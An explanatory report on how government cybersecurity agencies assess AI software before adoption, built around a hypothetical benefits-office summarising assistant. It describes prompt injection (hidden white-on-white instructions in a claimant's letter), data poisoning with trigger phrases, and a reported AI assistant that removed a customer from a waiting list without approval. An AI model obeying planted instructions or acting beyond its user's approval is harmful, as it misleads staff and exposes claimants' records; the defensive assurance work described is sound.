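# How national cybersecurity agencies check AI software before governments adopt it, and why assurance guidance goes out of date

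## What assurance means and who provides it

Government bodies use AI-based software for tasks such as searching networks for intruders, summarising documents and writing code. "AI-based software" covers any software whose behaviour depends on a model trained on data, including the ordinary code around that model. Before an agency gives such a product access to its records, someone has to judge whether it is secure enough for the work. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system meets stated security claims in a stated use. The use matters as much as the claims because an assistant that is safe enough for drafting press releases may be unfit for handling tax records.

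The term "assurance" came into computing from accountancy. *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), published by the UK government, defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, a product or an organisation. For AI, that something is trustworthiness, which includes fairness and transparency as well as security. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks, noted in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that security engineers and AI researchers had used the term differently since at least the 1980s. Security engineers use it to mean confidence that a system's features and procedures enforce its security policy. AI researchers can also use it to mean that the system is ethical, unbiased and explainable to a layman. National cybersecurity agencies mostly use the term as engineers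 do, and a hiring tool could be fully assured in that sense and still discriminate.

The UK government added that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". Much of the checking of AI falls short by that test. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

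GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (November 2026) helps explain why agencies want the software anyway. Defenders use generative AI to find flaws in source code and to process large volumes of network data quickly. Attackers use AI too. GAO describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services in February 2026 to exploit stolen passwords on poorly protected devices. It also describes a June case in which attackers used AI agents to test malicious code against security products. Waiting for perfect evidence before adopting defensive tools is therefore also risky.

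### Guidance, evaluation, certification and authorisation

People use "assurance" loosely for four activities. Suppose a US federal benefits office wants an AI assistant that summarises claimants' letters for staff.

The office can start with published guidance, which is general advice on building, buying or running AI software. CISA writes some of it, as do the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency that also protects military and intelligence systems, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body in the Commerce Department. The office can learn from guidance what to look for, but the agencies wrote it without seeing this particular assistant.

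Evaluation means examining a particular model or product and reporting the findings. At NIST this work belongs to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to its NIST page, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also looks for backdoors and other hidden behaviour in the systems of foreign adversaries. The benefits office should read such results with care, because testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon does not show whether a hostile letter could mislead the assistant.

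Certification is a formal finding that a product or service meets a fixed list of requirements. The UK government calls the underlying check conformity assessment. In the United States, FedRAMP does this work for cloud services, reviewing each service's security once so that many federal agencies can reuse the result.

Authorisation comes last, and only the benefits office can give it. A named official there decides to accept the risk of using this assistant for these letters with these staff. Another agency with more sensitive records could reasonably refuse on the same evidence.

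CAISSI has changed its name twice. It was the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name that NIST (2026) still used in March. The present name matches the wording of an executive order of 29 September, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which has federal bodies write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order adopts the existing legal definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), so the new term covers the same products. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording. Readers searching for federal guidance now need both terms. The new one appears in titles such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), while Giella (2026), in *Trump's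 superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found departments still mixing the two in December.

### Who can give orders

Most guidance is voluntary. In October 2026, a group of agencies led by CISA and NSA published advice on the isolated environments in which developers test their most advanced models. Johnson (2026) reported in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the advice was voluntary and was the federal government's most detailed guidance on the subject.

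CISA can also give orders, within limits. Under the U.S. Code's title on *Public Printing and Documents*, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) oversees information-security policy for federal agencies. The Secretary of Homeland Security, whose department includes CISA, may issue binding operational directives to carry out that policy, and OMB can revise or repeal any that depart from it. The Secretary may also issue an emergency directive to the head of an agency when a known or reasonably suspected threat puts that agency's information at substantial risk.

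Both kinds of directive apply to civilian federal executive branch agencies. According to CISA's *Cybersecurity Directives* page, they do not apply to national security systems or to certain systems of the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. They also do not directly bind state governments or private companies, although an order to agencies can indirectly affect suppliers. In June 2026 CISA (2026) ordered agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and let them defer lower-risk ones. FedRAMP (2026) then set 7 December as the deadline for adopting its own matching rules.

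The government has typically used the power this way. Between 2015 and August 2025, the directives mostly required agencies to repair known flaws, secure exposed equipment or improve their settings. A 2017 directive required them to remove products made by the Russian company Kaspersky. None dealt specifically with AI. CISA's orders have therefore mainly concerned software that agencies already run, and agencies have decided for themselves whether to adopt a product unless it was banned outright.

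NSA has the corresponding role for national security systems, which include those used for intelligence, military command, weapons and classified information. National Security Memorandum 8, a presidential memorandum of January 2022, gave it the power to issue binding directives to the agencies that run these systems, while for other systems it gives advice.

Most NIST guidelines are voluntary for agencies and companies, but some of its standards become compulsory for federal agencies once the Secretary of Commerce issues them. OMB then oversees compliance, and CISA's directives may not conflict with those standards. CAISI has no comparable way to impose requirements, and its agreements with developers are voluntary.

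Other countries divide the work differently. In the United Kingdom, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) publishes guidance and backs a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, while the AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced models. Australia's counterpart to CISA is the Australian Cyber Security Centre, part of the Australian Signals Directorate, and Canada's is the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. These agencies work mainly through advice. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, both certify products, and the BSI also sets minimum security standards for federal bodies. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency (CSA) can give directions to the owners of critical computer systems, such as those behind power and banking.

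### CISA's roadmap and the argument that AI is software

CISA took on a broader task in its 2023–2024 roadmap. Under the heading "Assure AI Systems", it committed to developing best practices and guidance to "assess and assist" the secure adoption of AI-based software by federal civilian agencies, companies, and state, local, tribal and territorial governments.

Under that heading, CISA planned to write advice on acquiring, developing and operating AI systems. It would find out whether the tools that produce a software bill of materials, a list of a product's components, could cover AI. It would also put an AI flaw through the existing process for reporting vulnerabilities, as a trial, and write guidance on red-teaming, in which people or programs test a system by playing the attacker. None of these plans committed CISA to inspecting a product before an agency adopted it. In its published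 answers to questions about the roadmap, CISA described its role as assessing possible risks to critical infrastructure and providing guidance to the people who run it.

CISA proposed to judge the effort by whether more organisations followed its advice. That is a weak measure, since an organisation can follow the advice faithfully and still run an insecure product. CISA conceded in the same document that good measures of effectiveness were hard to find. It has since marked every page of the roadmap "ARCHIVE". In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for much of the roadmap.

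The reasoning behind the roadmap has held up better than the plan. Christine Lai, CISA's AI security lead, and Jonathan Spring, its senior technical adviser, explained that reasoning most fully in a blog post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argue that an AI system is a type of software system that happens to do statistical processing, and that the security practices engineers already expect of software should apply to it from design to retirement. Programs that open model files should guard against malicious code inside them. Flaws in AI products should get the same public identifiers as other flaws, and bills of materials should list models and their data. Lai and Spring also say that suppliers should be responsible for security from the outset, an approach CISA calls "secure by design".

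Lai and Spring accepted that some problems peculiar to AI would still remain. Their main example was the adversarial input, which an attacker crafts so that a model misclassifies it. Such an input could make a car drive incorrectly or a security camera's software miss an object. The problem is similar in concept to malformed input, which engineers have long written programs to reject, but Lai and Spring judged it different in practice. They were also concerned about privacy, because attackers can sometimes extract training data from a finished model. A cautious agency would therefore restrict access to the model as tightly as access to the data.

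They nevertheless put these problems second, because an attacker who wants to change a model's output can often do it by breaking into the computer it runs on. Defences built for the model are of little use if that computer has a well-known vulnerability. This is sound advice on where to begin, but it gives an inspector much less help with the problems that remain once the ordinary vulnerabilities are fixed.

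### Why a trained model is hard to inspect

An inspector can usually check conventional software against its specification and, with patience, trace through the code why a given input produces a given output. A trained model has no full specification. Its developers write the code that trains it, but its behaviour comes from an enormous collection of numbers that training adjusts to fit examples. None of those numbers corresponds to a rule such as "never reveal a claimant's address". The inspector can therefore read all the code around the benefits office's assistant and still not know what it will do with an unusual letter.

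Because a model's behaviour comes from data, an attacker can change it without touching the code. Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the model misbehaves, for instance by treating any claim that contains a certain phrase as genuine. CISA's roadmap listed manipulating training data among the known attacks on machine learning. A code review would not expose the tampering, and a test would probably miss it unless the tester happened to try the phrase.

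A further weakness of language models is that they take in their operator's instructions and the material they must work on as one stream of text, with no fully reliable way to tell which words are the operator's instructions. Database programmers learned to avoid a similar problem by sending commands and data separately, so that a customer's name could not act as a command. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, to make the model do what the attacker wants. For example, a claimant might add a line in white type on white paper telling the assistant to report that staff have already verified the claim. Lai and Spring's advice to secure the underlying computer first does not help much against this, because the attacker can send the instructions in a letter without breaking in.

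The assistant may also produce different outputs from identical inputs, which is why GAO classes generative models as nondeterministic. Passing a test once therefore doesn't guarantee that the assistant will pass it again. If a malicious letter has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, a tester who tries it 20 times has about an 82% chance (0.99 to the power of 20) of seeing no failure. The office may receive thousands of letters a week, so it could encounter failures that the tester never saw.

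The damage from a successful attack depends on what the model can reach. An assistant that only summarises can produce a false summary, which an alert member of staff may catch. An agent is AI software that takes actions through tools or accounts. If the office gives its assistant an account that can approve payments, the line of white type could trigger a payment. The harness is the ordinary software that supplies a model's tools, memory, permissions and limits. A reviewer can inspect it by conventional methods and confirm that no payment leaves without a human signature, whatever the model produces. A reviewer might therefore approve one product and reject another built on the same model.

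## Defining the system and the claims to be checked

An assessor must first decide what to assess. The assistant depends on software, computers, records and people from several organisations. Suppose the benefits office now wants its assistant to summarise whole case files, which contain claimants' letters, doctors' reports and caseworkers' notes. The office connects over a network to the product's hosted model, which runs on the supplier's or a cloud company's computers.

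### Drawing the boundary

| Layer | In the benefits office | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained model that writes the summaries | Its developer, often a different company from the product's supplier |
| Harness | The software that passes text to the model, offers it tools and limits their use | The supplier, though the office may choose some settings |
| Application | The screens, sign-in and search that staff use | The supplier |
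| Hosting | The computers and network that run the product | A cloud company |
| Data sources | The case-file store and any searchable copy of it | The office, although outsiders write much of the content |
| Connected accounts | The account through which the assistant opens files | The office's system administrators |
| Users | Caseworkers and their managers | The office |

Usually only the organisation that runs a layer can produce evidence about it or repair it, so it matters who controls each layer. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, gives model developers the continuing work of defending against prompt injection. Organisations that deploy agents can isolate them, restrict their access and monitor their behaviour. Developers have an interest in leaving work to their customers, but this division matches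 what each side can change. The office, for example, can remove the assistant's access to a folder but cannot retrain the model.

The office has less control over its data sources than the table suggests. It decides which files the assistant may open, but claimants, doctors and other agencies write much of what those files contain, and any of them could hide instructions there.

The British defence laboratory Dstl recommends a wide boundary in *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), covering the algorithm, its data and hardware, the system around it and the other systems that system interacts with. The assessor should record anything outside this boundary as an assumption, with a reason for accepting it. For instance, the office cannot inspect the cloud company's buildings, so it may rely on a certificate. An unstated boundary causes disputes later. Spencer (2023),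 in *Assurance by Principle*, describes a British pilot in which a product's developer was unsure whether the evaluation should include the underlying operating system.

### The harness and its permissions

Published test results often describe a model, but buyers have reason to assess the system around it too. An update on harnesses from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which Digital Policy Alert dates to 13 July, describes the harness as the planning, tool use, output checking and coordination of agents around one or more models. It emphasises that the engineered system, "not the model alone", delivers capability. Recent cybersecurity benchmarks suggest that a good harness can matter as much as the model, and that mid-tier models in a capable harness can produce results comparable to those of the best models. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) reports a similar view from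 an information-sharing forum, that practical use in cyber defence depends on the design of the harness as well as access to the model.

The Australian update is about skill at finding and fixing software flaws and does not discuss permissions. Its reasoning applies even more strongly to permissions, because a model has none of its own and acts only through the harness. Testing the model alone would not distinguish a product that only reads files from one that deletes them.

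The assistant's abilities depend on the tools the harness offers and the rights of the account those tools use. Suppose the harness offers only a tool for reading files, but the account also has the right to delete them. The assistant will not delete anything in normal use, but an attacker who finds a flaw in the harness might. The account may also have wider access than the person using the assistant. If the account can open every file, a caseworker could get a summary of a neighbour's case that they have no right to see.

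The UK's NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, meaning that an attacker can trick them into using authority the attacker lacks. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, an NCSC specialist advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and reconsidering the use of a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. Australian officials are similarly urging controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. An assessor should therefore find out what the assistant could do if an attacker deceived the model.

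### Writing claims that can fail

A useful claim is one that evidence could show to be false. "The assistant handles data securely" is too vague, because people could disagree about whether a given finding contradicts it. Spencer gives a better example from an older British evaluation scheme: "Changes to the configuration shall be logged." An evaluator can change a setting and look for the log entry. In Spencer's fictionalised finding, checking this precise claim revealed that the system kept only limited logs, that staff read them only when a problem required it, and that some changes left no record.

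The wording also has to match what an evaluator can do. In the same scheme, an NCSC reviewer suggested replacing "ensure" with "demonstrate" in a plan of work, because an evaluator can only show whether something happens, not make it happen.

Claims about a model's behaviour often need a number, such as the attack success rate, which is the share of attack attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's goal. To claim with 95% confidence that this rate is below 1%, a tester needs about 300 independent attempts that all fail, since the chance of this at a 1% success rate is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The result covers only attacks like those in the test, so a cleverer attacker may succeed more often.

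For conventional software, engineers can usually break a broad requirement into precise ones and test each. Dstl warns that this works less well for AI, because the requirements may be vague and the pieces of evidence do not fit together as neatly. It also advises assessors to look for evidence against the system, and finding none probably means they have not looked hard enough.

### Principles-based assurance

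In 2021 the NCSC announced principles-based assurance, a scheme for organising claims and evidence about technology products. Earlier British schemes had mostly passed or failed products against detailed checklists. Helen L, head of the NCSC's technical assurance group, argued that checklists work best when people know exactly how they will use a product, "in a static environment, where threats don't change much", as UKAuthority reported. A checklist's writer has to foresee both the use and the attack, so if either changes, a product can meet every requirement and still be insecure. Chris Ensor, also of the NCSC, added that demanding the same high resilience from all technology would raise costs and reduce choice.

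Britain's experience with certificates supported the change. Spencer recounts how Common Criteria, an international certification scheme dating from the 1990s, became known as slow and expensive, while vulnerabilities in certified products raised doubts about its value. Britain introduced a lighter scheme in 2011, but it drew complaints about box-ticking. Policymakers also worried that buyers might choose a certified product over a better one because the certificate would protect them from blame. Britain stopped producing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 and in 2020 announced that it would end the lighter scheme.

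Under the new approach, the NCSC writes principles and authorises private "Trusted Labs" to evaluate products against them. The principles cover a product's design and functions, its development and its upkeep. Each describes an outcome and mostly leaves the design to the developer. For example, one principle requires cross-domain solutions, which pass information between networks with different levels of secrecy, to "protect against the unauthorised export of information". How well a product does this depends on who is attacking, so the evaluator has to decide what threat a typical customer faces.

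The lab organises its findings as claims, arguments and evidence, a method that Peter Bishop and Robin Bloomfield developed in the 1990s for showing that systems that could cause harm are safe. The evaluator divides a broad claim into narrower ones until each can be checked directly against evidence. The argument then explains why the narrow claims together justify the broad one. Older reports often left out that explanation, so readers could see many small test results but not why they showed that the product was secure.

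The benefits office could use the same method for the claim that no letter can make the assistant alter a case record. It would divide this into two narrower claims, that the harness offers no tool for writing to records and that the assistant's account has no permission to change them. The evidence would be the list of tools, the account's permissions and a failed attempt to write to a record. The argument connecting this evidence to the main claim is that the assistant can reach records only through that account. Later versions of the method also require a search for "defeaters", conditions that would undermine the argument. One defeater would be a separate program that automatically copies each summary into the record.

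By December 2023 the NCSC had principles in ten areas, including machine learning and cloud services, although some needed revision to fit the scheme. It had also run pilot evaluations of cross-domain solutions, in which its own staff reviewed and amended the labs' plans and reports. They could not do that for every product as the scheme grew. The scheme is mainly for products that a lab can inspect, which limits its use for a hosted model. An earlier set of cloud principles, from 2014, is a closer guide for the office because it accepts that customers must sometimes rely on a provider's assertions.

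Spencer, a researcher at the University of Warwick, supported the scheme but had reservations, based on more than 30 interviews, four workshops and reports from the pilot. The scheme was still taking shape, so these reservations concern possible problems rather than recorded failures.

Communication was one concern. In the older scheme for tailored evaluations, NCSC specialists who knew the customer wrote the summary. A Trusted Lab has to write for many possible customers, and each reader must judge whether the lab's assumptions fit their own organisation. Spencer recommended testing the reports on readers and studying the purchasing decisions people made with them.

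Reports may also be hard to compare because labs work within fixed budgets, products differ in complexity, and some evaluators will be more cautious than others. A report may leave out the evidence for claims that the lab considers proven, so a buyer may struggle to tell a thorough evaluation from a lenient one. A pass-or-fail certificate contains less information, but two certificates issued against the same checklist are easier to compare. It was also unclear who should update a report after someone finds a new vulnerability in the product.

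### The case-file assistant, before and after email

For the first use, the benefits office might write five claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Staff cannot obtain through the assistant any file that they could not open directly. | Account permissions, and a trial by two people with different access | The office. The supplier knows how the harness checks identity. |
| 2. The assistant cannot change a record, or send anything to anyone except the person who asked. | The list of tools, the account's rights, and failed attempts to write and send | The supplier has the list of tools. The office has the rest. |
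| 3. Case-file text goes only to the named hosting service, which deletes it within 30 days, and nobody trains a model on it. | The contract, retention settings and hosting certificate | Mostly the supplier and the cloud company |
| 4. Hidden instructions change an important fact in the summary in fewer than 1% of attempts. | Red-teaming results for the complete product | The office or its testers |
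| 5. For any summary in the past year, the office can find out who requested it and which files the assistant read. | Logs for a sample of known requests | The supplier, unless the office keeps a copy |

The office can check much of this itself, but claim 3 depends heavily on trust. It can read a promise to delete text, and perhaps see the setting, but it cannot confirm that every copy has been deleted from someone else's computers.

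Six months later, staff want the assistant to email claimants about missing documents. The supplier adds an email tool, and the office gives the assistant's account a mailbox. The model has not changed, so the results of any earlier test of the model alone still apply.

Claim 2 now fails, because the assistant can send messages to other people. Claim 3 fails too, because case-file text can reach any address the mail system accepts. Claim 1 may still be true, but it limits only what staff can see, not what outsiders can see.

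Claim 4 needs new tests and probably a stricter limit. When the worst result was a misleading summary, staff had a chance to catch it. Now an attacker may try to get someone else's file sent out. If each malicious letter has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 100 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. The logs behind claim 5 must also record each message and its recipient.

The office also needs new claims. It might require that the assistant write only to the address on the claimant's record, that no message include material from another person's file, and that a caseworker approve the text, attachments and recipient before each message is sent. If the mailbox also receives mail, it becomes a new data source, because anyone who knows the address can send text to the model without going through the case-file system.

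Email also allows actions that the office cannot reliably undo. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) highlighted an August news report about an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes, removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval and could not reverse the change. Emailing a medical report to the wrong person would do far more harm.

The office may not need to give the assistant this power. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which CISA and NSA helped write, recommends considering other solutions for repetitive tasks where possible, since they may carry less risk than an agent. The assistant could draft each message for a caseworker to send from their own mailbox. Claim 2 would then hold again, although staff would still have to read the drafts carefully.

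### Common errors

Assessors sometimes approve a product without specifying its use. Spencer's fictionalised sample report, based on the pilot, describes a file-transfer product that by design does not check incoming files for malware. That may be acceptable if another system scans the files first, but dangerous if none does. The benefits office would make the same mistake if it added email to the summarising assistant and still relied on another agency's approval.

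Connected data is easy to leave out of the system definition because it is not supplied with the product. The assistant may search a copy of the case files instead of the originals. If an administrator restricts access to a file but the copy keeps the old permissions, claim 1 fails even though the store holding the originals works correctly. New data can also change how the assistant behaves. Dstl advises testing again after every change to the data, algorithm or hardware, so connecting another folder should prompt a new check.

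Other assessments rest on claims too vague to disprove, such as "appropriate safeguards protect personal information". Before testing begins, the assessor should ask the claim's writer what result would make them reject it, and rewrite the claim if the writer cannot answer. Even a precise claim may not establish what the assessor needs to know. Spencer warned against treating the defensive techniques listed under each NCSC principle as boxes to tick, because a product can include them all without meeting the principle. The benefits office could confirm that the assistant logs every request and still miss an attack because nobody reads the logs.

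## Turning published guidance into checkable requirements

The benefits office based its five claims on what it knew about its own work. It can use published guidance to find what it overlooked, such as how an outsider who finds a flaw in the assistant would report it. But its publishers mostly wrote this guidance as advice, so an assessor first has to turn it into claims that can fail a check.

### What the main texts ask for

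Much of the later guidance builds on NCSC and CISA's *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023. According to CISA, 23 cybersecurity organisations co-signed the Guidelines, which cover four stages of a system's life. During design, the provider considers who might attack the system, whether the task needs AI at all and which actions to restrict. During development, it checks its own suppliers, tracks its models and data, and records their origins. During deployment, it protects the model and the computers around it, and prepares for incidents. In operation, it logs and monitors the system, manages updates and shares what it learns.

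NCSC and CISA address their guidance to providers because users "do not typically have sufficient visibility and/or expertise" to evaluate the risks. This is true of the benefits office, and it is a good reason to hold suppliers responsible. But the office still has to judge the product, even if its staff can see little of it.

The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) came earlier and apply to anyone who develops, deploys or operates a machine-learning system. The NCSC wrote them by red-teaming a generic machine-learning project instead of a particular product. For each principle, it explains the reasoning, sets goals and suggests ways to meet them.

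The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is easier to turn into tests, because it has numbered provisions and names the roles responsible for most of its 13 principles. Under the Code, the benefits office would be a "system operator" and the assistant's supplier a "developer". The Code is voluntary, but it uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. For example, it requires developers to test their products but only recommends that they share the findings with operators. A supplier could therefore meet every requirement and still refuse to show the office its test results.

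The Code became the basis for ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, with provisions that closely follow the British ones. ETSI (2025) counted 72 "trackable" principles under the 13 main ones when it published an earlier version that April.

Several American texts cover narrower tasks. CISA describes *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), from NSA's AI security centre and its partners, as guidance for organisations that deploy and operate AI systems developed elsewhere. It is mainly for those that run the systems on their own computers or in a private cloud. Under the guidance, they should verify model files before use and restrict access to the model's weights, the trained numbers that determine its behaviour. The benefits office uses a hosted model and cannot do this itself, so it would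 have to ask the supplier.

*AI Data Security* (2025), also from NSA, CISA and partners, covers the data that organisations use to train and run AI. It recommends recording where data came from, using digital signatures to detect changes, and encrypting sensitive data. NIST's SP 800-218A (2024) adds AI-specific tasks to the institute's general list of secure development practices. It is for companies that build models, companies that build products on them, and buyers.

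NIST has two more projects under way. One, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*, will select and adapt controls, meaning specific security measures, from NIST's general catalogue. It will include overlays for generative assistants, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. The benefits office would start with the overlay for assistants, and would also need the one for single agents if it let the assistant send email. By late October 2026 NIST had released a concept paper and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay, but no full public draft.

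The other project adapts NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework, a list of security outcomes, to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first bears directly on whether the office's assistant is secure. NIST planned to release a fuller draft in 2026. The project page, now titled NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists the project's status as reviewing comments.

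The European Union's counterpart, CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is also still a draft. It comes from the EU's other two official standards bodies and is meant to support the cybersecurity requirements of the EU AI Act. It has sections on testing for data poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information, and one on acceptance criteria.

| Text | Issuer and date | Written for | Force | Status |
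|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning principles | NCSC, August 2022 | Anyone developing, deploying or operating machine learning | Voluntary | Revised in 2024 |
| Guidelines for secure AI system development | NCSC and CISA, November 2023 | Mainly providers | Voluntary | Final, with regular reviews promised |
| Deploying AI Systems Securely | NSA, CISA and partners, April 2024 | Organisations running AI developed elsewhere | Voluntary | Final |
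| SP 800-218A | NIST, July 2024 | Model developers, product developers and buyers | Voluntary | Final, and a source for the overlays |
| UK Code of Practice | UK government, January 2025 | Developers, operators and those who control data | Voluntary | Final, but due to change to match the ETSI standard |
| AI Data Security | NSA, CISA and partners, May 2025 | Organisations that train or run AI | Voluntary | Final |
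| EN 304 223 | ETSI, December 2025 | The same groups as the UK Code | Voluntary | Final, replacing the April 2025 version |
| Control overlays (COSAiS, now COSIS) | NIST, from August 2025 | Users and developers of AI systems | Guidelines based on controls that bind US federal agencies | Concept paper and one outline |
| Cyber AI Profile (now Cyber SI Profile) | Megas and colleagues, December 2025 | Organisations managing AI-related security risk | Voluntary | Preliminary draft |
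| prEN 18282 | CEN-CENELEC, May 2026 | Providers of high-risk AI in the EU | No legal force yet | Draft |

### Shared advice and gaps

The finished texts give much of the same advice. They recommend that organisations record where models, data and software came from, protect model weights from theft and tampering, and give people and programs only the access they need. They also recommend keeping logs and planning for incidents.

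The guidance is less consistent on secure defaults. NCSC and CISA want providers to make the most secure setting the default, which helps customers who never change their settings. The UK Code has no separate provision on this. The government intended the Code as an addendum to a general code for software, so an assessor who used the AI code alone would miss some ordinary measures. CEN-CENELEC's draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity. Assessors who rely only on AI-specific guidance could therefore miss the ordinary vulnerabilities that Lai and Spring put first.

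Other advice appears in only some of the texts. Under the UK Code, operators must tell users before updating a model, and must securely delete data and configuration details when retiring a system. The NCSC advises developers to use a model no more complex than the job requires. The Code recommends independent security testers, and Johnson reported that the advice CISA, NSA and CAISSI gave AI developers in October 2026 also calls for independent, external auditors.

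NCSC and CISA endorse "radical transparency", while the NCSC's earlier principles, in discussing what to release publicly, warn that details of a model's design and training data can help an attacker. A supplier might cite that warning when it declines to answer the benefits office's questions, but it can show records to an assessor in confidence.

Suppliers can sometimes use the same evidence for several texts. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) reports that the organisation has mapped its standard to NIST's Profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. Such a mapping shows that two texts cover the same subject, but the assessor still has to check whether evidence gathered for one is enough for the other, since one may require a written policy and the other proof that staff follow it.

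### From a provision to a test

An American benefits office is not required to use a British code, but it can borrow the wording. The assessor first works out who has to act, because evidence for a provision aimed at developers has to come from the supplier or the company that trained the model. The assessor then replaces words such as "appropriate" and "accessible" with conditions that can be observed, and names the evidence that would show they are met.

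The pass condition should be in writing before the evidence arrives, or the assessor may be tempted to accept whatever the supplier sends. It also helps to ask how a supplier could satisfy the wording while doing nothing useful, and to add another step to the test if there is an easy way.

The three examples below start from the UK Code. The numbers in the pass conditions are illustrative, and an office with more sensitive records might choose stricter ones.

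#### A policy for reporting flaws

The Code requires developers and system operators to "implement and publish a clear and accessible vulnerability disclosure policy". Such a policy explains how outsiders can report a security flaw and what will happen when they do. Compliance is easy to verify because most of the evidence is public.

The benefits office could require the supplier to publish a policy covering the assistant, accept reports of prompt injection as well as ordinary software flaws, and say how soon it will reply. The evidence is the policy and the supplier's response to a real report. The office will probably find a minor flaw during its own trial, which it can report through the public route rather than through its usual contact at the supplier.

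The supplier passes if someone without an account can find the policy, the policy covers this product and both kinds of flaw, and a person who understands the report replies within five working days. An automatic acknowledgement does not count.

A supplier could nominally meet the provision by publishing a page and leaving the mailbox unread, but the trial report would show this. It could also exclude the model's output from the policy and so reject many reports of prompt injection, which is why the requirement mentions prompt injection explicitly. Even a quick reply does not show that the supplier fixes reported problems. To check that, the office would need the dates of past reports and repairs, which only the supplier can provide.

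The provision also applies to operators. The office may already comply with it, because in 2020 CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to publish such policies.

#### Records of training data

Developers often train models on text from public websites, some of which an attacker may have altered. The Code notes that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. It therefore requires them to document how they obtained public data. It also recommends that they record at least the source, such as a web address, and the date and time of collection. If a developer later learns when a page was poisoned, it can use these records to check whether it trained its model on the altered version.

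The office could require the developer to be able to state, for any item of public training data, where it came from and when. The evidence is the developer's records, checked against the data. This check requires the developer's cooperation, since nobody can reconstruct the records by using the finished model.

An independent auditor could draw 59 items at random from the training data and ask for the record of each. The developer passes if all 59 records include a specific source, date and time. Passing gives 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of items lack such a record, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. The auditor should also give the developer a list of web addresses and ask which ones it collected and when, which is closer to what the developer would have to do after a report of poisoning.

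A developer could meet the wording of the requirement but not its purpose by picking the sample itself, or by giving "public web data" as the source of everything. A supplier that adapted another company's model could also produce excellent records for the small dataset it added but none for the much larger one used in the original training. The auditor must therefore choose the sample, and the requirement must cover both datasets.

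The office's supplier may be unable to help because it buys access to a model that another company trained. If that company refuses an audit, the office has only an unchecked statement and should record the requirement as unverified. Even if an audit succeeds, complete records do not show that the data is clean.

Records of changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model, are easier to check. The Code recommends that developers keep an audit log of these changes and says they "may" show it to customers. The supplier could make a harmless change while the assessor watches, then show the new entry. If an employee types the entries by hand, though, this demonstration does not show that the log is complete. The assessor should ask whether anyone can change the prompt without creating an entry.

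#### Resistance to attack

The Code also requires developers and system operators to ensure that their systems "withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". Nobody can currently verify that a general-purpose language model withstands adversarial attacks.

Taken literally, the requirement would be that no letter can make the assistant depart from its instructions. Testing every possible letter is infeasible. Even if letters were exactly 100 words long and used a vocabulary of only 10,000 words, there would be 10^400 possible sequences. Engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a small program behaves correctly for every input, but they have no comparable proof for a large language model. The assessor therefore cannot write a pass condition, because one successful attack would show that the assistant fails the requirement, but no number of failed attacks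 would show that it passes.

The bodies that write the guidance accept this limit. The NCSC wrote that it will never be possible to assure complete security against adversaries, because new techniques keep appearing and existing defences have significant limitations. CEN-CENELEC likewise offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

A supplier can still submit convincing and accurate paperwork from which the office learns little about how the system would handle a new kind of attack. For example, it might submit a long red-teaming report containing only attacks that its filters already blocked, or explain that it uses adversarial training, which means training the model on examples of attacks.

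The office can replace the unverifiable requirement with narrower ones. It can check its fourth claim, that hidden instructions succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, for a named set of attacks on a particular date. It can also check the limits that apply after an attack succeeds. The NCSC recommends using components outside the model, such as fixed rules, to restrict the model's effect on the wider system. For example, a rule in the harness could block outgoing messages.

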